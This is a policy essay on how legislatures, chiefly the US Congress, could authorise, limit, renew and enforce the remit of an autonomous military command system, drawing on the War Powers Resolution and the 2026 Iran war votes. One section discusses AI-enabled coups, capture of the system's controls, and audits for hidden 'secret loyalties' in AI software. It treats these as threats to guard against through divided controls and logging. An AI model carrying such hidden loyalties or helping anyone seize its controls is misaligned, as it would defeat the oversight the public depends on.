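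The response to a communications failure should depend on which link has failed. If the commander can reach the system but the duty panel cannot reach the commander, the system can keep operating within its existing limits. The commander should still be able to pause it or narrow those limits, but nobody should be able to loosen them until the panel is back in contact.

If the law does not choose a default, officers will probably choose one themselves. In June 1950, two days after the Korean War began, General Curtis LeMay of the US Strategic Air Command secretly arranged with the general in charge of the base that stored his bombs for LeMay's command to take them if a nuclear attack cut off contact with the president. British prime ministers deal with the same problem by writing letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who are to open them only if an attack has destroyed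 the government. An elected politician writes these letters, but they are secret. A legislature can do better by debating the default and putting it in the remit.

### Who could capture the controls

An override protects the public only while the right people hold it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Even dictators today depend on other people, they note, because they need soldiers to use force and officials to govern. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general who knows this may never give the order. Machines that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle to seizing power.

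The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. A system that shoots at missile launchers is far less capable, and nobody could govern a country with it. But a plotter who had it would need fewer people to cooperate. A headquarters with hundreds of staff might shrink to a few dozen, and armed drones have no crew aboard who could refuse orders.

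The power to stop the system can also be misused. An operator who blocks 39 of the day's 40 ground strikes has in effect chosen which one goes ahead. A panel that paused the interceptors over one city could threaten the government there without ordering a strike. The log should therefore record every block and pause with the name of the person who ordered it, and the oversight body's staff should check these records for patterns.

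Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, access to the most advanced systems for several parties, and audits for secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies in the software to serve a particular person. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. For the regional system, a second supplier's model could check every ground strike that the first one proposed. A plotter would then have to corrupt two companies instead of one, but the government would have to pay for two sets of tests, and both models might misidentify the same refrigerated lorry if they had learned from similar data.

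The same reasoning favours dividing the controls among different offices, so that nobody can both change what the system does and order it into action. Operators and the commander could reduce force on their own. The commander and the duty panel would both have to agree to restart ground strikes or widen a parameter. The test director would have to approve any new software, using a cryptographic key that neither the commander nor the supplier holds.

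The division of authority applies only to changes that increase the use of force, so the usual objection that a war needs one commander is less persuasive here. The division could still cause harmful delays. If the enemy began to fire from a new type of vehicle, the system might have to ignore those vehicles for several hours while two offices considered the change, and human officers would have to attack them until then. Such delays are acceptable because the division makes the system hard to steal.

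Dividing the controls works only if the offices are independent. If a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each of three such offices, the chance of winning over all three is one in a thousand. But a person who can appoint and dismiss all three officials, as the president can in the United States, needs to find only three willing replacements. Divided controls would therefore do a good deal to stop an ambitious general or a dishonest contractor, but much less to stop a president. An authorisation that expires unless the legislature renews it would constrain a president more.

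## Renewing, amending and enforcing the limits

If Congress authorised the regional defence system with no end date, the president could veto a later bill to withdraw the authorisation. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A president backed by 34 senators or 146 representatives could therefore keep the system running. Under a sunset clause, the authorisation ends on a set date unless Congress renews it, so either chamber can end it by not passing a renewal.

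| Who wants the system to stop | No end date | Sunset clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 senators | It continues | It stops if they can filibuster the renewal |
| A majority of one chamber | It continues | It stops |
| Majorities of both chambers, against the president | It continues | It stops |
| Two thirds of both chambers | It stops | It stops |

The filibuster is the Senate practice that lets 41 of the 100 senators keep most bills from reaching a final vote.

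Recent history fits the table fairly well. The 2001 authorisation against the September attackers and the 2002 authorisation for the Iraq war had no end dates, and Congress repealed the 2002 authorisation only in December 2025. The law behind the secret collection of telephone records had an end date. It lapsed for a day in 2015, and Congress renewed it in a form that ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a renewal.

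That law also had a loophole that let investigators keep using the expired powers in cases that had begun before they expired. A similar clause for the command system would let a war that started in May continue under an authorisation that ended in June.

Letting the authorisation expire would also not prohibit use of the system, because the president could claim to be running it under his own constitutional powers. Congress should therefore pass a permanent ban on using the system without a current authorisation, and make each authorisation a temporary exception to the ban. According to Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, even the executive's lawyers accept that the president's power to use force without Congress's approval exists "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it". However, they have sometimes suggested that such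 restrictions may not apply in self-defence, and a president would certainly describe intercepting missiles as self-defence.

### A lapse in the middle of a war

The draft remit expires on 30 June. If Congress has not renewed the authorisation and the enemy launches a large attack on 1 July, officers will have to do the system's work by hand. Unless about 100 trained operators are on duty, people in the region will probably die.

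Members know this, so they would find it hard to vote against renewal during a war, which makes the sunset clause weaker in practice than the vote arithmetic alone would make it. The clause also gives every faction something to bargain with. House leaders attached a voter identification bill to the defence authorisation in July 2026, and somebody would surely try the same with an urgently needed renewal.

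Congress can make a lapse in authority less dangerous by giving the system's functions different end dates. Authority for ground strikes could end on 30 June and authority for interceptors 60 days later. Officers can direct 40 ground strikes a day themselves, so the first lapse would be tolerable, and members could vote against renewing that authority without leaving towns undefended.

A fixed timetable would also help. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law on the use of force without Congress's approval, sets deadlines for some votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution*, the second chamber must vote within three days of a measure reaching its floor, and negotiators who cannot agree must report their disagreement within 48 hours. A renewal bill could follow a similar schedule, starting 90 days before the end date.

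As Anderson points out, the 1973 law requires committees to report certain resolutions within 15 days but provides no clear remedy if a committee ignores the deadline. To avoid this mistake, the drafters should let any member call up a renewal bill on the sixteenth day, with no filibuster. Forty-one senators could then no longer end the authorisation by blocking a vote, but a majority of either chamber could still end it by voting against renewal. Each chamber can change its own rules at any time, so the timetable would depend partly on the chambers' willingness to keep it.

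### The 60-day clock

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto near the end of the Vietnam War, already contains something like a sunset clause for wars. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into situations where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must stop using those forces within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation, extends the period or is physically unable to meet. The president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the forces safely. According to the text on GovInfo, the 60 days begin when the report is "required to be submitted", so a president cannot lawfully avoid the deadline by not reporting.

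Presidents have avoided acknowledging that the 60-day clock has started. They submitted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, but the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* found that only one cited the provision that triggers the clock. That report concerned the rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized in 1975, and the fighting was already over. The law doesn't assign anyone outside the executive to declare that the 60 days have begun.

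The 1973 law also let Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president does not sign. Most lawyers think *Chadha* made this provision invalid. In 1983 Congress added a fast procedure in the Senate for joint resolutions, which have the force of law but can be vetoed by the president.

### When a strike does not count as "hostilities"

The law does not define "hostilities", though the word's meaning matters a great deal for uncrewed forces. A House committee said in 1973 that it chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation before anyone had fired. Two years later the State Department described hostilities more narrowly, as a situation in which American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces".

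In 2011 the Obama administration relied on a narrow reading of the War Powers Resolution to continue air strikes in Libya past the 60-day limit. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* lists the administration's four reasons: the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. The means included Predator drone strikes. Members of both parties rejected the argument, but Congress did not stop the operation.

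By 2 November 2025 the Trump administration had killed 65 people in 15 strikes on boats that it accused of smuggling drugs. A senior official told the Washington Examiner that the War Powers Resolution applies to placing American personnel "in harm's way". Drones had carried out most of the strikes, and American personnel were too far away for the boats' crews to endanger them, so the administration did not consider the operation to be hostilities.

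If that reading is right, a military can avoid starting the clock by keeping its people out of danger. An uncrewed force making 40 ground strikes a day could make about 7,200 in six months without starting it. The Justice Department's constitutional test has a similar gap. In 2011 the department defined a war that needs Congress's approval as "prolonged and substantial military engagements", typically with significant risk to American personnel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*. A long uncrewed campaign therefore might not count as war or as hostilities.

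Just Security has the better argument, though the executive's position has some merit. Many members who voted for the law in 1973 wanted to stop presidents from sending Americans to die in unauthorised wars, and losing a drone doesn't kill its operator. But Congress was also reacting to Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, and presidents of both parties later reported missile strikes as hostilities even when Americans were in little danger. A country hit by 7,200 strikes is also likely to retaliate, perhaps against people far from the drones.

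The argument would not fit the regional defence system perfectly, since its crews are under missile attack. A government could instead claim that forces already in an area before the fighting began were never "introduced" into hostilities, an argument described by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2026). This could apply to the region's batteries, which would have been there for months.

President Trump found another way around the 60-day limit in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. As the deadline approached, the administration argued that an April ceasefire had stopped the count, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. On 1 May the president wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated", and in July he notified Congress that military action had restarted on the 7th. This would be easier with an autonomous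 command system, since a commander could switch the software off for a day every two months to restart the count.

A statute on the command system should therefore avoid the word "hostilities". It could instead apply to every use of force that the system directs, whether or not anyone on its own side is at risk and wherever the weapons were beforehand. The authorisation should end on a calendar date, so that a pause cannot restart the time limit.

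### How Congress voted on the Iran war

The Iran war is a good test of what Congress can do about a war the president has already started. These were the main 2026 votes on directing him to withdraw American forces.

| Date | Chamber | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 May | Senate | Bring a joint resolution out of committee | Passed, 50 to 47 |
| 3 June | House | Concurrent resolution | Passed, 215 to 208 |
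| 23 June | Senate | The same concurrent resolution | Passed, 50 to 48 |
| 24 June | Senate | Advance the joint resolution from May | Failed, 47 to 50 |
| 23 July | House | A second concurrent resolution | Passed, 214 to 208 |
| 23 July | Senate | Advance a Senate resolution | Failed, 47 to 49 |
| 15 September | House | A third concurrent resolution | Passed, 220 to 204 |
| 24 September | Senate | A House-passed concurrent resolution | Failed, 49 to 50 |
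| 19 November | Senate | The House's September resolution | Failed, 48 to 51 |

The resolution approved on 23 June was the first concurrent resolution to pass both chambers under the 1973 law's withdrawal procedure. Both chambers had passed two joint resolutions before, as Anderson notes, but President Trump vetoed them in his first term. The June resolution had little visible effect. According to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*, the president ignored it, and American strikes resumed two weeks later.

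Members have less reason to resist pressure when their vote has no legal force. The Senate's majority lasted one day, until two Republicans changed position after the president and his envoys lobbied them. Alacaci (2026), in *US Senate blocks resolution seeking to end US role in Iran conflict*, reports that one of them, Rand Paul, voted "present" to give the president more room to negotiate peace. In November, Senator Thom Tillis opposed a measure like one he had backed in September. He told CBS News that the measure was "just a statement from Congress" and that he had already made his own statement.

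If the war had needed a renewal in June, the 215 representatives who voted against the war could have ended its legal authority by themselves. Because no renewal was required, they needed enough votes to override a veto, and they were 75 short.

*House rebukes Trump in vote to restrict his Iran war powers* (Kim, Main and Rimmer, 2026) reports that some Democrats argue the June resolution was binding and point out that no court has ruled on such a measure. Anderson doubts that it has the force of law but thinks it can still matter legally. The executive bases much of its claimed power on Congress's long habit of not objecting, and a formal objection by both chambers weakens that claim. This argument is plausible, but it helps only if someone can bring the question before a judge.

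### Funding conditions

Congress can also use an annual appropriation like a sunset clause, because the Pentagon has to come back for more money and either chamber can refuse. In June 1973 Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have cut off money for bombing Cambodia. The government still needed funding, so he accepted a later bill with a cut-off date of 15 August, and the bombing stopped that day.

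Congress would find it harder to stop an autonomous command system by cutting its budget. The military would pay for the guns, drones and crews anyway, and the software costs little to run by comparison, so a cut might change nothing. Congress should instead forbid the use of money from any act to operate the system outside its remit. The ban should cover every act because the Pentagon can often move money between accounts, as it did for the border barriers in 2019. Officials who knowingly spend money against such a ban commit a crime, though nobody appears ever to have been prosecuted for it.

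Legislators can bargain over the limits each year only if they also approve the money each year. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked for about $1.1 trillion in ordinary appropriations and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. According to The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst said in May that the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group would rise from $225 million to $55 billion. MeriTalk reports that the reconciliation request included $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

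Reconciliation weakens control over such programmes because a party with narrow majorities can fund them for several years at once without any opposition votes. The 2025 reconciliation law, for example, made its defence money available until September 2029. Senate rules also let opponents strike provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, so a detailed remit for a command system would probably not survive.

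Once the Pentagon has signed contracts, a later Congress has much less to withhold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of the 2025 money almost a year after the law passed. But Greenberg Traurig reports that the Pentagon claims to have committed 97.5 per cent, or $148.5 billion, by the end of September 2026. If both figures are right and count the same thing, the Pentagon committed about $72 billion in three or four months. Multiyear contracts also leave a later Congress less to withhold, and the committee warns that they lock up a growing share of the budget.

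The 2027 plan had not succeeded by mid-November. The House had approved a budget outline with room for only $60 billion of the $350 billion, and the Senate had not approved one. Senate appropriators instead moved nearly $69 billion of the request into their annual bill. They said they wanted predictable funding, but the change would also let Congress keep deciding on that funding each year.

Funding a war can also weaken Congress's case against it. Past presidents have cited military appropriations as approval for a conflict, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether they count as approval, according to Talking Points Memo's *The One Real Lever Congress Has to Stop Trump’s Iran War*. Under the War Powers Resolution, courts should not infer approval from an appropriation unless its text specifically grants it. The Justice Department nevertheless argued in 2000 that Congress had authorised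 the Kosovo war by funding it. Every appropriation for the command system should therefore state that it does not extend the system's remit.

### Why courts rarely decide

Judges usually dismiss disputes about war before reaching the merits, so a court order is an unlikely remedy when a president ignores a statute. One reason is standing, the requirement that the person suing has suffered a specific injury. Another is the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some matters to the elected branches.

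The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015) describes how members of Congress sued unsuccessfully to enforce the resolution during the 1999 air war over Kosovo. The war lasted 78 days, past the 60-day limit. The House had refused to declare war or order a withdrawal, tied on authorising the air strikes, and then helped to fund them. The trial judge saw no clear conflict between Congress and the president, and held that the members lacked standing.

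People harmed by strikes have done little better in court. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the US government had linked to al-Qaeda. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question. A court would probably dismiss a suit by the family of a lorry driver killed across the border for the same reason.

Congress could improve its chances of having a court hear a war powers case. Anderson notes that several courts have suggested they might hear one if Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse", and that a resolution passed by both chambers would be good evidence of this. The Supreme Court has also suggested that a whole chamber may sue where individual members cannot. Congress has never brought such a case as an institution, but it could authorise one by concurrent resolution, which does not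 need the president's signature.

Precise limits would also help courts enforce the statute. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that judges can decide whether a statute validly binds the president, even in a dispute about foreign policy. A judge can determine whether the system fired 70 kilometres beyond the border when the statute allowed 60, but would be much more reluctant to rule on whether a strike was "excessive". The president could still argue that the limit invades his command powers, and the war might end before a final ruling.

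Courts can rule on whether a deployment needed legislative consent, as Germany's did. In 2003, German crews flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war without the Bundestag's consent. An opposition party took the government to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2008 that the government should have sought that consent. Under the court's test, consent is needed if crews are likely to be drawn into fighting, whether or not they have fired. This is a better test for machines than the American one, but the ruling came five years after the operation, too late to affect it.

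### Changing the moral specification

A government will need to change a moral specification during a war, and if it has no lawful way to do so, it will be tempted to reinterpret the text. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that policy on autonomous weapons ought to change more often than it has. The technology probably does warrant more frequent changes. A workable procedure for making them would have three parts.

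The oversight body reviews the specification before each renewal. Its staff compare predicted civilian deaths with later estimates and list the kinds of cases in which officers most often rejected the system's proposals. Seven of the nine members must vote to loosen a rule on ground strikes, but only five to tighten one. In the United States, these votes can only be recommendations, so Congress would write the outer limits into the renewal and an executive official would adopt the details.

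In an emergency, the commander may tighten a rule on ground strikes immediately. The commander and the duty panel must act together to loosen one, and the change must stay within the statute's outer limits and expires after 14 days. To prevent the commander from renewing it indefinitely, the change may not be repeated within 90 days unless the oversight body has voted for it or, in the United States, the responsible official has approved it after a waiting period.

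Each entry in the record of changes contains the old and new wording or number, the reason, the evidence, the names of those who proposed and approved the change, and its expiry date. Staff can protect the record with the same chain of codes that protects the system's logs.

Suppose the enemy begins to launch missiles from ordinary lorries, and the commander wants the system to fire at 80 per cent certainty instead of 95. If destroying a launcher prevents two deaths, this change lowers the weight given to wrongly killing a driver from 38 prevented deaths to 8. Of the strikes made right at the threshold, one in five would hit the wrong lorry, instead of one in 20. At 40 ground strikes a day, the emergency change could affect up to 560 strikes in the 14 days before it expired. It may be justified while missiles are landing, but it is too large a moral change to leave in place without a vote.

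The record must also cover interpretations. The lawyers who decided that the boat strikes were not hostilities changed the effect of a statute without amending it. A memo declaring that any lorry near a launch site counts as "a launcher that has fired" would change the effect of the remit in the same way. The statute could forbid officers to rely on an interpretation until it is in the record and the oversight body has a copy. The chapter of the US Code that contains the War Powers Resolution offers a partial precedent, since it requires notice to Congress of changes to the legal and policy frameworks for using force.

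### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from 3 January 2027, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* cites a projection of 258 House seats. These large majorities are still four votes short of ending a filibuster, and 11 senators and 32 representatives short of overriding a veto. Not every Democrat will vote with the party either, since Senator John Fetterman has consistently opposed the Iran resolutions.

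The new majority will be able to hold hearings, summon officials, demand documents, choose which bills reach the floor, and pass concurrent resolutions without Republican votes. Adam Smith, in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a new subcommittee for investigations. Either chamber could also authorise a lawsuit, but none of these steps would compel the president to change the limits on a weapon.

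Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects Democrats to need bills that the president needs, and some Republican votes, to restrict the war. In his first term, President Trump vetoed Congress's attempt to end American involvement in Yemen's war, but later accepted some limits on that involvement in the annual defence law because he wanted the rest of the law. Congress can also override a veto when both parties care enough, as it did with the defence authorisation for fiscal 2021.

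The current funding law expires on 11 December 2026. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that some influential Democrats prefer another short extension, which would leave the real negotiation to the new Congress. Senate Republicans have urged their colleagues to pass a reconciliation bill before January. If that bill included the drone money, the new majority would lose much of its leverage over autonomous weapons before taking office.

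No autonomous command system has an authorisation that Democrats could let expire. Withholding their votes gives them leverage only where the Pentagon wants something new, such as money for drones or wider buying powers for the Autonomous Warfare Command. They could offer these in return for a permanent ban on autonomous command, with exceptions that Congress would have to authorise for no more than a year at a time. President Trump might well refuse. If he accepted, a later president would need both chambers to renew each exception, even if Democrats had lost their majorities by then.
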